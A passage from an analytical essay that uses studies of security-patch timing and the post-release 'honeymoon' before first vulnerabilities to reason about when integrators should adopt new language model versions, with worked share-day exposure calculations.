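System administrators have a similar problem with security patches, which are updates that fix known security holes in software. A patch may break something, but an unpatched machine is open to attack. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) proposes waiting to patch until the expected loss from a bad patch falls below the expected loss from a break-in.

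Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of software vulnerabilities. Of these, 112 had a patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). The median time before a vendor announced that a patch was bad was 17.5 days. The mean was 64.2 days because a few announcements took much longer, including one that took 500 days. They recommended applying patches after either 10 or 30 days. Adam Shostack, who worked on the study, later summarized it in a mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*, writing that about one patch in six gets replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

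The data support some delay, but the choice of 10 or 30 days is weakly supported. Beattie and colleagues had no usable figures for the chance of a break-in, so they couldn't calculate the best day from their equation. They chose 10 and 30 days because the curve of resolved problems bends at those points, and acknowledged that with so few cases the bends might be due to chance.

The rule itself is also slightly wrong, because the sum of the two costs isn't generally lowest on the day they are equal. Suppose the expected cost of a bad patch starts at 18 and falls by 5% a day, while the expected cost of a break-in grows from zero by 0.5 a day. The costs are equal after 16 days, but their sum is lowest after 12.

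Patches also differ from most new model versions because a patch exists to close a particular hole, and waiting to install it leaves that hole open. A patch is more like the replacement that a provider releases after somebody finds a flaw in a model. An integrator then has to choose between a version with a known flaw and one that nobody has used for long. It can avoid that choice by going back to an older snapshot, if the provider hasn't retired it.

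Beattie and colleagues say in a footnote that their advice would become "much less effective" if everyone followed it. That matches the difference between 6.5 and 27 share-days in the model.

### The quiet period after a software release

A 30-day wait may also be too short to learn anything. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured how long 700 releases of 38 popular programs went before anyone disclosed an exploitable vulnerability. The median was 110 days, and the range was one day to more than three years.

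Ordinary bugs are usually found fastest just after a release. But in 62% of the releases Clark and colleagues studied, more time passed between the release and the first vulnerability than between the first vulnerability and the second. They call this early quiet period the "honeymoon" and say it occurs because attackers need to learn a program before they can find its weaknesses.

The effect is probably real, but smaller than the paper suggests. If people found vulnerabilities at a constant average rate, the first interval would be longer than the second in about half of all releases. The share was 50% for releases from 2001 and 49% for those from 2004, so the paper's claim that the effect is strong in every year doesn't hold. Many of the 700 releases also share code and vulnerabilities, so they amount to far fewer than 700 independent cases.

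Some of the figures are hard to reconcile, because the median for a whole group should normally lie between the medians of its two parts. The typical first interval was 1.54 times as long as the second for all releases together, but 1.23 times for open-source programs and 1.48 times for closed-source ones. The 110-day figure doesn't depend on this ratio, but it is based on when a vulnerability became public, and attackers may have known of it earlier.

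If language models have a similar quiet period, the chance of discovery per share-day starts low and rises as people learn how the model behaves, rather than staying constant. A month without bad news would then be weak evidence that a version is safe, particularly against deliberate misuse.

Clark and colleagues also found that 77% of the first vulnerabilities existed in earlier versions of the program. Staying on the old version gives no protection from an inherited flaw, because everyone has it until the replacement comes out and for b more days on average. Exposure after the new version's release is therefore T + b, whatever the value of a. With T = 30, that is 37 share-days for fast leavers and 120 for slow ones. If 77% of model flaws were inherited, the benefit of entering slowly and leaving quickly, compared with doing both quickly, would shrink from 23.5 share-days to 5.4. Nobody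 has published such a percentage for language models. Successive models may share training data and methods, though they don't share code as two versions of a browser do.

### Where the assumptions matter most

The calculation assumes that the replacement is sound. In the patch study, three of the 19 patches that vendors reissued were faulty again (16%). If the same proportion of model replacements had a similar flaw, also found after 30 days, expected exposure with equal lags would rise from 30 to about 36 share-days. Integrators that upgrade quickly would be among the first exposed to any new flaw.

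The calculation also leaves out flaws that the new version fixes. If the old version has such a flaw and it is equally serious, each day spent on that version also counts as exposure. If the market keeps moving off the old version at the same pace throughout, this adds 7 share-days with 7-day lags and 90 with 90-day lags, bringing total exposure to both flaws to 37 and 120 share-days, respectively.

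Share-days count one person's exposure for 30 days the same as 30 people's exposure for one day. In the fast market, 99% of use runs on the flawed version at some point, for about 30 days on average. In the slow market, only 28% does, but for about 106 days. If the flaw causes harm on first use, for example by leaking a customer's details, the slow market is better off. If the harm builds up over months, as emotional reliance may, the slow market could be worse off even though its total share-days are the same.

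Harm may also grow faster than the flawed version's share of use, because many products can fail at once. A customer who gets wrong visa advice from one travel site can check another, but that doesn't help when both sites run the same flawed version. On the day the flaw is discovered, 99% of use in the fast market is on that version, compared with 28% in the slow one. If daily harm grew with the square of the share, total harm would be 23.1 units in the fast market and 4.5 in the slow one, even though both have an exposure of 30 share-days.
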